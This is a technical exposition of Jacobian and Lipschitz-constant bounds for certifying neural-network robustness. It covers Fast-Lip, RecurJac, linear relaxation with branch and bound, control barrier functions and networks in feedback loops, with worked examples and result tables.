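Fast-Lip starts from bounds on every pre-activation and sorts the ReLU neurons into three groups: always active (slope 1), always inactive (slope 0) and unstable (slope anywhere from 0 to 1). In a network with two layers of weights, the derivative of output j with respect to input k is

J_jk = Σ_r W(2)_jr · s_r · W(1)_rk

where s_r is the slope of hidden neuron r. The always-active neurons contribute a fixed amount C, and the inactive ones contribute nothing. For the unstable neurons, Fast-Lip adds up the negative products of weights to get N and the positive ones to get P. The derivative then lies in [C + N, C + P].

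For example, suppose one active neuron has the weight product 2, and two unstable neurons have the products 3 and −1. The derivative lies in [2 − 1, 2 + 3] = [1, 5]. Some allowed choice of slopes reaches each end, so the interval is exact if the slopes can be chosen independently. It can still be wider than the true range, because there may be no input that switches one unstable neuron on and the other off.

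For a third layer, Fast-Lip treats these intervals as the incoming derivatives of the second hidden layer. If a neuron in that layer has the interval [p, q], it passes on [p, q] when always active, 0 when always inactive, and [min(0, p), max(0, q)] when unstable. Fast-Lip multiplies the results by the next weights, adds them up, and repeats this for each later layer. For a ReLU network, this gives exactly the interval product computed from the input side.

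Weng and colleagues recommend running the same calculation from the output side. An image classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, so the intermediate matrices are smaller.

### Why Fast-Lip loosens with depth

An unstable neuron in an early layer affects many neurons in the next one. Fast-Lip gives each of these effects its own interval, so dependency loss occurs when a later layer combines them. The loss can be large in a wide layer. If 1,024 weights have equal size and random signs, the size of their sum is typically about 32 times that of one weight, while the sum of their absolute values is 1,024 times that of one weight.

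This happens again at every layer. Meanwhile the pre-activation bounds also get looser with depth, which makes more neurons count as unstable.

Weng and colleagues measured the effect by the certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which a method proves that no image in range receives a chosen wrong label. On networks with 20 neurons per layer, the exact solver Reluplex could find the true radius. Fast-Lip's certified radius was 35% of the true radius with two layers (0.0270 versus 0.0777) and 21% with three (0.0142 versus 0.0682).

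The table gives average radii over 100 images for larger networks. Fast-Lin, from the same paper, is an early form of linear bound propagation that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The last column gives the size of the smallest change an attack found that alters the label, so the true radius cannot be larger.

| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lin ÷ Fast-Lip | Attack |
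|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 1.2 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 1.8 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 3.1 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00030 | 0.0017 | 5.7 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 13 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 17 | 0.022 |

Both methods certify smaller radii on the deeper networks, but Fast-Lip's radius shrinks much faster. On MNIST, it falls by a factor of almost ten from two to four layers, while the size of the change needed for an attack stays about the same.

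### The RecurJac recursion

RecurJac keeps more of the cancellation by using the signs of the derivatives it has already bounded. Let

Y(l) = W(L)·D(L−1)·W(L−1)···D(l)·W(l)

be the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to the inputs of layer l. The algorithm starts with Y(L) = W(L) and works backwards to Y(1), which is the full Jacobian. Each step uses

Y(l−1) = Y(l)·D(l−1)·W(l−1)

For a single output, entry k of the new matrix is a sum over the neurons r of layer l−1:

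Σ_r Y_r · s_r · w_rk

Here Y_r, the entry of Y(l) for neuron r, lies in a known interval [p_r, q_r]. The slope s_r lies in [a_r, b_r], and w_rk is a fixed weight. To find a lower bound, RecurJac groups the neurons by whether the sign of Y_r is known.

If p_r < 0 < q_r, the sign is uncertain and RecurJac uses ordinary interval arithmetic. The term is at least b_r·p_r·w_rk when w_rk is positive and at least b_r·q_r·w_rk when w_rk is negative.

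If Y_r never changes sign, then neither does Y_r·w_rk. The slope that makes the term smallest is a_r if this product is positive and b_r if it is negative, whatever the exact size of Y_r. RecurJac fixes the slope at that endpoint, s*_r, but does not replace Y_r by its interval. Instead, it expands Y_r by one more layer:

Y_r = Σ_i Y(l+1)_i · s_i · W(l)_ir

Substituting this into the sum over the known-sign neurons, and adding over r before i, gives

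Σ_r Y_r · s*_r · w_rk = Σ_i Y(l+1)_i · s_i · M_ik, where M_ik = Σ_r W(l)_ir · s*_r · w_rk

The merged matrix M contains only fixed numbers, so any cancellation inside it is exact. The right-hand side has the same form as an entry of Y(l), with M in place of W(l). It is therefore a derivative of a network with one layer fewer, and RecurJac can bound it by the same procedure. The complete recursion for the lower bound is

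lower bound on Y(l−1)_k = (interval terms for uncertain signs) + lower bound on [Y(l+1)·D(l)·M]_k

The recursion stops when only one layer of uncertain slopes remains, because Fast-Lip's two-layer formula is then exact for free slopes. The upper bound uses the opposite endpoints, which gives a different merged matrix. RecurJac runs separately for each output of the network, since the signs differ from one output to another.

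For a network with H layers, the recursion takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. It works for any activation whose slope is bounded and never negative, such as ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU, but not for SiLU or GELU.

### Two small examples

Suppose the derivative with respect to the two first-layer outputs is (1 + d, 1 + d), where d in [0, 1] is the slope of an unstable second-layer neuron. Suppose also that both first-layer neurons are always active and that their weights from some input are 1 and −1. The true derivative with respect to that input is (1 + d) − (1 + d) = 0.

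Interval multiplication from the output side encloses each 1 + d in [1, 2], then subtracts the intervals to get [−1, 1]. RecurJac finds that both entries are positive, fixes the two first-layer slopes at 1, and merges the weight matrices into M. Each second-layer neuron receives the two first-layer outputs with equal weights, so every entry of M is 1 − 1 = 0, which makes the derivative 0.

Multiplying from the input side also gives 0, because it combines the same two matrices first. RecurJac's advantage over both orders appears when each of them loses a different cancellation. Let the first of the two first-layer neurons be unstable, with slope s in [0, 1], and give the second layer three neurons, each adding the two first-layer outputs. Two of these are always active, with output weights 2 and −1. The third is unstable, with slope d and output weight 1. The derivative is then

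(2 + d − 1)·(s − 1) = (1 + d)·(s − 1)

which ranges over [−2, 0] for free slopes.

| Method | Bound on the derivative |
|---|---|
| Interval product from the output side | [−2, 1] |
| Interval product from the input side | [−3, 1] |
| RecurJac | [−2, 0] |

Working from the input side loses the cancellation between the output weights 2 and −1. Working from the output side keeps it, but treats the two occurrences of 1 + d as unrelated. RecurJac starts from the output side and finds that 1 + d is positive. For the lower bound, it sets s to 0, which combines the weights into −(1 + d), and this is at least −2. For the upper bound, it sets s to 1, and everything cancels to give 0. This upper bound proves that the output never rises with the input. The other two methods don't prove this, so only RecurJac allows the sign rule here.

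If the sign of Y_r is uncertain, RecurJac has no advantage for that neuron. Such neurons are more common in large boxes, where more slopes are uncertain.

### Backward and forward versions

RecurJac can also start at the input by applying the same algorithm to the transposed product. This forward version usually gives slightly tighter bounds. Pre-activation bounds are tightest in the early layers, so the forward version begins with the narrowest slope intervals.

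The backward version repeats the algorithm for every output and the forward version for every input, so a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images needs 10 backward runs or 3,072 forward runs. Zhang and colleagues timed both versions on one processor core, using a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons. The backward version took 10.5 seconds to compute one local Lipschitz constant, while two forms of the forward version took one hour and five hours. The simpler layer-by-layer method took 2.4 seconds.

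### From entries to a local Lipschitz constant

A local Lipschitz constant is a bound, valid on a given region, on how much the output changes per unit of input change. To get one from an interval Jacobian, take the largest absolute value M_k in the interval for each input k. For one output, the constant depends on how one measures the input change:

| Measure of the input change | Local Lipschitz constant |
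|---|---|
| Largest change in any one input (ℓ∞) | Sum of all the M_k |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | Square root of the sum of the M_k² |
| Sum of all the changes (ℓ1) | Largest M_k |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 constants can be too large even when every M_k is exact, because different entries may reach their maxima with different slopes. The ℓ1 constant avoids this problem because it depends only on the largest entry, and with one hidden layer Fast-Lip bounds each entry exactly for free slopes. This explains an exception in Fast-Lip's results on the two-layer MNIST network, where it certified a larger ℓ1 radius (5.10) than Fast-Lin (3.88) or a much slower method based on linear programming (4.47).

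RecurJac reduces this loss for the ℓ∞ constant by treating all the derivatives of known sign together. If a derivative never changes sign, its absolute value is either the derivative itself or its negative, so the sum of these absolute values is a signed sum of derivatives. RecurJac adds or subtracts the corresponding columns of the first weight matrix and runs the recursion once more on the combined column.

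For example, suppose the derivatives with respect to two inputs are s and 1 − s, where s in [0, 1] is the slope of one unstable neuron. Bounding them separately gives M = (1, 1) and a constant of 2. Because both derivatives are non-negative, RecurJac adds the two columns before bounding them. The slope s cancels, which leaves the exact constant, 1.

A simpler bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. This bound is exact only if every layer stretches the signal as much as possible, but a signal that one matrix has stretched the most rarely points in the direction that the next matrix stretches the most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if these directions are random, the largest stretch across two matrices and the activations between them is only about 1/π of the product of their norms. In that idealised case, the bound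 for a network with five weight matrices is about 100 times too large. On the three-layer MNIST network above, the norm product certified a radius of only 0.00007, compared with 0.0124 for Fast-Lip.

Zhang and colleagues found that RecurJac's constants were up to 100 times smaller than Fast-Lip's on small regions. As the region grows, the constants level off at a value that holds for every input. Even this global constant was orders of magnitude smaller than the norm product.

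### The certified radius

A classifier assigns the label with the highest score. For a correctly labelled image s of class c and a wrong class j, the margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The label cannot change to j while g stays positive. If K is a Lipschitz constant of g on the region within distance R of s, then g can fall by at most K times the distance from s. The image is therefore safe from class j at every distance below

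min(R, g(s)/K)

The limit R is necessary because K may not hold outside that region. A larger R usually means a larger K, so the verifier searches for the best trade-off. To certify the image against every wrong class, it takes the smallest of the radii.

This calculation rearranges the mean-value form. In the running example, the output at the midpoint exceeds −0.1 by 0.317, and K is 0.607. The ratio of these numbers is 0.522, slightly more than the 0.5 needed to cover the whole box.

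Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the true radius well is hard. When the change to the input is measured in the ℓ1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of the radius unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof encodes set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Each set becomes an input and each element becomes a hidden neuron, so the smallest change that alters the network's decision corresponds to the smallest cover.

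### Integrating the constant over growing radii

The bound K·R assumes that the margin could fall at the worst rate of the whole region all the way from s to its edge. Near s, however, a smaller region applies, and its constant is usually smaller. Let K(t) be a Lipschitz constant on the region within distance t of s. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove the tighter bound

|g(x) − g(s)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ K(t) dt ≤ K(R)·R

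for every x within distance R of s.

The proof cuts the straight line from s to x into n equal pieces. If x is at distance R, each piece has length R/n, and piece i lies entirely within distance t_i = i·R/n of s. The output can therefore change by at most K(t_i)·R/n along that piece. Adding the pieces gives

|g(x) − g(s)| ≤ Σ_i K(t_i)·R/n

and as n grows, this sum approaches the integral. For a point closer to s, the integral stops earlier and cannot be larger. The inequality with K(R)·R holds because the smallest valid constant never decreases as the region grows.

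The sum is a sound bound for any n, so a verifier does not have to compute the integral exactly. Each additional piece requires another Jacobian bound.

In the running example, K(0.5)·R is 0.607·0.5 = 0.303. K(0.25) is 0.504, so splitting the radius into two equal pieces gives 0.25·(0.504 + 0.607) = 0.278. The integral is 0.245. Using it instead of K(0.5)·R tightens the output bound from [−0.086, 0.521] to [−0.028, 0.462].

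With one input, a verifier could get a tighter result by bounding the derivative only on each newly added piece, as in the variant of the mean-value form that moves outward from the centre. With hundreds of inputs, the region between two nested boxes is not a box, so it is simpler to use K(t) for the whole larger box.

### What RecurJac achieved

The main comparison with Fast-Lip used MNIST networks with three and four layers and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Some were trained normally, and others were trained adversarially, on images altered by up to 0.3 per pixel to mislead the network. The table gives average certified radii over 100 images, with the second most likely class as the wrong label.

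| Network | Training | RecurJac | Fast-Lip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Ordinary | 0.0226 | 0.0180 | 25% |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | 0.1157 | 0.0964 | 20% |
| 4 layers | Ordinary | 0.0210 | 0.0160 | 31% |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | 0.0735 | 0.0423 | 74% |

The gain was larger on the deeper networks, as expected from a method that preserves cancellation between layers. RecurJac used the integral bound with 30 pieces to compute its radii, so if Fast-Lip did not use that bound, part of the gain comes from the integral.

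The comparison covers only methods based on Lipschitz constants. Weng and colleagues had earlier tested adversarially trained networks of the same size, also with the second most likely class as the target. Fast-Lip certified radii of 0.0969 and 0.0413, almost the same as in the table, so the networks were probably the same. Fast-Lin, which uses linear bound propagation, certified 0.1473 and 0.0958. RecurJac's radii therefore seem to be closer to Fast-Lin's than Fast-Lip's were, but still smaller.

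Zhang and colleagues also used the signs of the Jacobian's entries to check for stationary points, where every derivative is zero. If one derivative keeps its sign throughout a region, the region contains no stationary point. They trained networks of 2 to 10 layers with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that has a small positive slope for negative inputs, and tested 500 images of the digit 1. For the two-layer network, RecurJac ruled out stationary points for all possible inputs. For deeper networks, the region where it could rule them out shrank steadily. They took this as a sign that the best adversarial examples are harder to find in deeper networks, but the shrinkage could also come from RecurJac's bounds getting looser with depth.

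Later work has kept the slope intervals but changed the steps that follow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) derives the intervals from the known range of a network's normalised inputs, then uses them to tighten an optimisation problem that bounds the Lipschitz constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) alternates between bounding slopes and bounding Lipschitz constants. At each layer, it uses the Lipschitz constants found so far to limit how far each neuron's input can move, which narrows the slope intervals used to compute the next constant. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* still uses the plain interval product, and takes the norm of the interval Jacobian as a certified local Lipschitz constant for any box. Shi and colleagues kept RecurJac's backward pass but replaced its intervals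 with linear bounds.

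## Linear relaxation of the Jacobian, and branch and bound

RecurJac preserves cancellation only for derivatives whose sign is already known. In 2022, Shi and colleagues removed most of this restriction by applying linear bound propagation, the technique used in CROWN, to the Jacobian.

### One graph for the network and its derivative

CROWN operates on a computation graph, which lists a network's operations and the results each one uses. The chain rule is also a sequence of operations, so Shi and colleagues append it to the same graph. The added part computes the backward product that RecurJac bounds, from Y(L) = W(L) to Y(1), the full Jacobian. The pre-activations of layer l link the two parts because the slopes in D(l) depend on them. A program builds the second part by going through the first, much as automatic differentiation does, so the method also handles convolutional layers.

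The method first bounds every pre-activation, which determines the slope intervals. It then bounds the entries of each Y(l), starting at the output. To get a local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, it adds a last node that sums the absolute values of an output's derivatives. It carries a linear bound on this sum back through Y(1), Y(2) and so on to Y(L), whose entries are known weights, so the bound becomes a number. Multiplying by a slope and taking the absolute value are the two nonlinear operations along the way, and both need bounding lines.

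### Bounding the product J·d

Take one unstable ReLU neuron. Let J be the derivative of the network's output with respect to this neuron's output, with known bounds L and U, and let d in [0, 1] be the neuron's slope. For any given J, the product J·d lies between 0 and J:

min(J, 0) ≤ J·d ≤ max(J, 0)

If J is never negative, this reads 0 ≤ J·d ≤ J, and both sides are already linear in J. The same is true if J is never positive. If L < 0 < U, each side has a bend at J = 0. The upper side is the ReLU function of J, and the straight line above it joins its two end points, (L, 0) and (U, U). The line below the lower side joins (L, L) and (U, 0). This gives

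L·(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J·d ≤ U·(J − L)/(U − L)

For J in [−1.5, 1.5], the upper line is 0.5J + 0.75 and the lower line is 0.5J − 0.75. At J = 0, where the product is 0, the upper line gives 0.75, while interval arithmetic gives 1.5. The lines are 1.5 apart everywhere, while the flat interval bounds are 3 apart. For any L and U of opposite sign, the area between the lines is half the area between the flat bounds.

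With another activation, d lies in an interval [a, b], and the upper bound becomes max(aJ, bJ). This function is also convex, so the line through its endpoints still lies above it, even if a is negative. The method therefore covers SiLU and GELU, which RecurJac does not cover.

The absolute value needs only an upper line, which again joins the end points. For J in [−1, 2], it is (J + 4)/3.

### Why these lines are the best

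Shi and colleagues prove that any other valid line is strictly looser at every J between L and U. For the upper line, this follows because a valid line must be at least 0 at J = L, where d can be 0, and at least U at J = U, where d can be 1. The upper line given above takes exactly these values, so any different valid line is higher at one or both ends, and hence everywhere in between.

The lines for J·d need no tuning. In CROWN, no single lower line is best for an unstable ReLU, because different slopes are tighter at different points, so α-CROWN searches for good slopes.

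The theorem concerns one neuron at a time and lets J and d vary independently. It doesn't make the bound on the whole Jacobian optimal, since some combinations of slopes may never occur for any input.

### RecurJac as the case with flat bounds

If the method uses the flat bounds L ≤ J·d ≤ U whenever the sign of J is uncertain, it gives the same Jacobian bounds as RecurJac, provided both start from the same slope intervals. RecurJac uses flat bounds even for most neurons that are always active, although J·d equals J for these neurons and needs no relaxation.

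A small network shows the cost. Suppose the output's derivative with respect to each of two first-layer neurons is J = 2e − 1, where e in [0, 1] is the slope of a later unstable neuron. The first of the two neurons is unstable, with slope d, and the second is always active. Their weights from the input are 1 and −1, so the derivative with respect to the input is

J·d − J

For free slopes, this expression ranges over [−1, 1]. RecurJac can't determine the sign of J, so it bounds each term by [−1, 1] and returns [−2, 2]. The linear method replaces J·d by its upper line, 0.5J + 0.5, and combines the terms before substituting the bounds on J. This gives an upper bound of 0.5 − 0.5J, which is at most 1. The lower line gives a lower bound of −1 in the same way, so the linear method recovers the exact range.

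### Branching on unstable neurons

When time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the result with branch and bound. They pick an unstable neuron and consider two cases. Its slope d is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so J·d becomes 0 or J and the relaxation error at this neuron disappears. The two cases also cover the kink, because each derivative is linear in d and a sum of absolute derivatives is therefore largest at d = 0 or d = 1.

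The program keeps a pool of cases. In each round it takes a batch of the cases with the loosest bounds, splits one neuron in each, and computes bounds for the new cases. The loosest bound left in the pool is the answer, so the user can stop at any time and still have a sound constant.

To choose which neuron to split, the program multiplies (U − L)²/2 by the coefficient of the neuron's product in the current linear bound. The first factor is the area between the two lines, which the split reduces to zero. The coefficient reflects how strongly an error at this neuron affects the result.

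Splitting a neuron leaves the bounds on all other neurons unchanged, so the search can retain combinations of slopes that no input produces. On a synthetic network of depth 4, branching ended at a bound of 12.36, while LipMIP, the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis, found a Lipschitz constant of 12.32. Branching stopped after 16 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, so the loosest case had no unstable neuron left to split. The impossible combinations of slopes probably explain the remaining gap.

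### Measured constants

The table gives ℓ∞ local Lipschitz constants, where smaller is tighter. The image results are averages over 100 test images, and the synthetic result is for one point with 16 inputs. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear | Linear with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, depth 8 | 181 | 195 | 35.6 | 30.3 |
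| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | – |
| TinyImageNet, 4-layer convolutional | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | – |

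RecurJac's program could not handle the four largest networks, so Shi and colleagues computed its results for those networks by using flat bounds in their own code. These four comparisons isolate the effect of replacing flat bounds with linear ones. The linear bounds are tighter by a factor that grows with depth, from 4 to 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 5 to 28 on TinyImageNet. On the synthetic network of depth 8, RecurJac was looser than the plain product of norms, while the linear bound was five times tighter than the product.

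Branching cut the constant by 42% on the small MNIST network, which has 40 hidden neurons. It cut the constant by only 0.3% on the convolutional network, which has almost 9,000, because a minute of splitting resolves very few of them.

The linear method took 5 seconds per image on the small MNIST network, compared with 0.2 seconds for RecurJac. On the convolutional MNIST network, the linear method took 8 seconds and RecurJac took 115, because RecurJac's implementation represents convolutions as full matrices. The largest network took 137 seconds per image. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult.

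In one test, on a synthetic network of depth 2, RecurJac gave a tighter bound than the linear method did without branching (15.45 against 16.00). The likely cause is that the two programs computed different pre-activation bounds, since linear bounds cannot be looser than flat bounds when the slope intervals are identical.

### What the constants are worth as output bounds

If K is the constant on a region of radius r, each class score moves by at most K·r, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 2K·r. Shi and colleagues don't report the score gaps of their networks. For scale, under the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, a gap of 4.6 between two classes means odds of 99 to 1, and a gap of 9.2 means about 10,000 to 1.

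For the synthetic network with three layers of width 64, the constants with branching are:

| Radius r | K | Largest change in a score, K·r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 15.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 16.30 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 32.70 | 6.54 |

At radius 0.1, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 3.3, so a label with odds of 99 to 1 cannot change. At radius 0.2, the gap could shrink by 13.1, enough to change even a label with odds of 10,000 to 1. Adding up the changes over growing regions, as Zhang and colleagues did for RecurJac, reduces the bound on the change in a score from 6.54 to 4.87, but the gap could still shrink by 9.7.

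The results are much worse for the image networks. The paper gives no input radius for them, so this estimate uses the smallest visible change, one grey level out of 255 in every pixel. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the constants hold on a region of this size. A score could then change by up to 1.6 on the small MNIST network, 21 on the convolutional one, 73 and 4,115 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and 18 and 98 on the TinyImageNet networks. Constants computed for this radius might be lower, but certifying a gap of 9.2 on the larger CIFAR-10 network would require reducing them by a factor of about 900.

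Only the first of these bounds is narrow enough to certify a typical label. On the deep networks, the bounds are still far too wide to be useful, even after a 12-fold or 28-fold improvement. If two scores have similar gradients, bounding the derivative of their difference can give a constant much smaller than 2K, but Shi and colleagues report no such constants.

### A test of monotonicity

Bounds on the Jacobian can also prove the sign of a derivative, without a comparison with score gaps. Shi and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the Adult dataset, which records people's personal details and whether they have a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its whole range in the data while holding the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income output with respect to that feature was always positive. The table shows the share of people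 for whom each method proved this.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the output falls for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses. The test can't establish this, because a proof may also fail when the bounds are loose over a wide range. With only one input varying, a program could follow the network's linear pieces and count the monotone cases, which would show how many each method missed.

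If the network has a separate score for each income class, the proof should use the derivative of the difference between the two scores, because the predicted probability of high income rises only if the high-income score rises faster than the other.

### Slopes that depend on the input

The interval [0, 1] is the only useful description of an unstable ReLU neuron's slope. A smooth activation's slope changes gradually with the pre-activation, so *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* bounds the slope between two lines. For tanh, both lines are usually parallel to the chord that joins the slope's values at the two ends of the pre-activation interval, with one line shifted down and the other up until the slope lies between them.

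In the running example, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 1], the first neuron's slope falls from 1 to 0.420, and its lines are 1 − 0.580x and 1.090 − 0.580x. The second neuron's slope, including its weight of 1/2, lies between 0.5 − 0.107x and 0.524 − 0.107x. Subtracting gives

0.476 − 0.473x ≤ dy/dx ≤ 0.590 − 0.473x

At x = 1 the lower line is still at 0.003, so the derivative is positive on the whole box. The sign rule then gives the exact output range, [0, 0.299], without splitting. The interval Jacobian, [−0.080, 0.607], includes both signs, but the lines show that the derivative is positive because they bound both slopes as functions of the same x. The 2022 method would not have helped here, since the network has only one hidden layer and J is a fixed weight.

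In a deeper network, the derivatives of successive layers all vary, and the method has to bound their products. It uses the McCormick relaxation, which follows from the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂], then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

a·b ≥ a₁·b + b₁·a − a₁·b₁

The upper ends give a second lower bound, and mixed pairs of ends give two upper bounds. Any weighted average of two valid bounds is also valid.

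The line for J·d is a special case because the range of J is symmetric about zero. For J in [−1.5, 1.5] and d in [0, 1], the two upper bounds are 1.5d and J + 1.5 − 1.5d. Averaging them cancels d and leaves 0.5J + 0.75. The first bound alone, with d at most 1, gives RecurJac's flat 1.5. When the range of J is not symmetric, equal weights don't cancel d. The 2025 paper still uses equal weights throughout, but suggests that gradient descent could tune them.

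The method works from the output to the input, multiplying in one layer at a time and rewriting each bound in terms of the previous layer's pre-activations. This gives a lower and an upper bound on every derivative, both linear in x.

### Gradient bounds for control barrier functions

The method's purpose is to check control barrier functions, which certify that a physical system can stay safe. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is a control input within fixed limits. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state. The states with B(x) ≥ 0 must all be safe, and for each of them some allowed u must satisfy

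∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) + B(x) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes. On the edge of the region, B is 0, so some control must keep B from falling and the system never has to leave. Further inside, B may fall, but not too fast. (The general definition replaces the last term with any strictly increasing function of B that is zero at zero.)

When B is a neural network, the condition contains both its output and its gradient. The method bounds the output with CROWN and the gradient as above. It encloses f and g with first-order Taylor expansions plus an error box, and uses the McCormick relaxation again for the products of the gradient and the dynamics. This gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition.

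The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so evaluating the linear bounds at the corners can prove that the condition holds. If that fails, the method tries the opposite bounds, which can prove a violation. If both attempts fail, it splits the simplex across its longest edge.

The experiments compared the method with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, on tanh networks. On two problems with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, more than 300 times as long in each case. dReal timed out on a third network of this size and on one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The new method took 25 seconds on the first of these and 145 seconds on the second.

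The number of simplices limits the method more than the size of the network does. Another network with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and three million simplices. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from bounding the slopes with lines, because they don't test a version that uses plain intervals instead. dReal also differs from the new method in that it propagates intervals rather than linear bounds and doesn't process batches of regions on a GPU.

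Smooth networks can also be handled by splitting neurons. The 2024 branch-and-bound framework of Shi and colleagues supports multiplications and general computation graphs. A network together with the chain-rule computation of its Jacobian is such a graph, so the framework could in principle bound the Jacobian of a tanh network by splitting neurons.

### Bounding a norm directly

Some methods skip the individual derivatives and bound the size of the whole Jacobian. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* bounds the ℓ2 constant, which compares the Euclidean length of the output change with that of the input change. It starts from one inequality per neuron. If the neuron's slope lies in [a, b], its input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then

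(Δh − a·Δz)·(Δh − b·Δz) ≤ 0

The method multiplies these inequalities by non-negative weights and adds them, choosing the weights to make the constant that follows from the sum as small as possible. LipSDP, an earlier method, finds all the weights in one semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that needs a great deal of computation for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* solves one small problem per layer and passes a matrix to the next, so its running time grows linearly with depth. Its fastest variant replaces each small problem with a formula.

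The local version computes each layer's slope intervals by applying the mean-value form to every neuron's input. Narrower slope intervals never worsen the optimal constant from the full semidefinite program. The paper's general rule for the slope interval is correct, but its tanh formula takes the largest slope from the endpoint nearer zero. This is unsound when the interval contains zero, because the largest slope is then 1.

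Both approaches loosen the output box. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* takes a ball as its input region, and the smallest ball containing a box with n inputs and half-width r has radius r·√n. For a function that returns its first input, bounds on each derivative give the exact change of ±r, while the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 gives ±r·√n. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the ℓ2 bound is 28 times too wide.

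Bounding each derivative separately ignores how the derivatives depend on each other. For example, the gradient of the distance from the centre of a box always has length 1 but can point in any direction, so each derivative ranges over [−1, 1]. If the box has n inputs and half-width r, adding the largest possible changes from each input gives a bound of n·r. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, which is 1, gives r·√n, the exact distance to a corner. For 784 inputs, the bound from separate derivatives is therefore 28 times too wide.

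A norm also discards the signs of the Jacobian's entries. The exact Lipschitz constant of the running example on [0, 1] is 0.5, which gives the output bound 0.217 ± 0.25, or [−0.033, 0.467]. This is wider than the exact range that the sign rule gives once the derivative is known to be positive. Using a single constant for all outputs also makes the output box equally wide in every direction. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* can avoid this by computing a separate constant for each output, but it can't recover the signs.

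The size of the region can determine which approach gives the smaller constant. Shi and colleagues converted LipSDP's ℓ2 constant for the synthetic network of width 64 into an ℓ∞ constant by multiplying it by √16 = 4. The result, 27.27, holds for all inputs. At radius 0.1, the linear method was tighter, with 17.45 before branching and 16.30 after. At radius 0.2, it gave 40.34 and 32.70, so LipSDP was tighter despite the factor of 4.

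## Networks that control a physical system

In a feedback loop, a neural network reads the state of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and sets its input, such as the steering angle. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. If the plant's state x changes at a known rate f(x, u) and the network N sets the input u, the loop follows

x′ = f(x, N(x))

This is similar to a neural ODE, except that the network supplies only the input and a formula from physics supplies the rest.

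A typical verification task is to prove that a vehicle starting anywhere in a given box of states reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. Over-approximation errors build up because the box computed for each time step is the starting point for the next. A box that is too wide loosens the bounds on the network's output, which makes the next box even wider. If over-approximation widens the box by 10% at each step, the box is 2.6 times as wide as it should be after ten steps.

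### Losing and keeping the controller's effect

An inclusion function for f takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains the value of f at each of them. IBP and the mean-value form both provide inclusion functions for a network. The difficulty in a feedback loop is combining the network's inclusion function with the plant's.

In the loop x′ = x + u, a network controls the state x by setting u = −2x. The state would move away from zero without the controller, but with it x′ = −x and the state returns to zero. If x starts in [−1, 1], the simplest method bounds the network's output over the whole box, which gives u in [−2, 2], and then bounds the plant separately. The upper end of the box may then rise at an initial rate of 1 + 2 = 3. After one second, the box is 20 times as wide, while the true range has shrunk to 37% of its initial width. The bound is loose because it allows x = 1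 together with u = 2, although the controller outputs 2 only at x = −1. Substituting u = −2x before using the box removes this dependency loss and gives the exact range.

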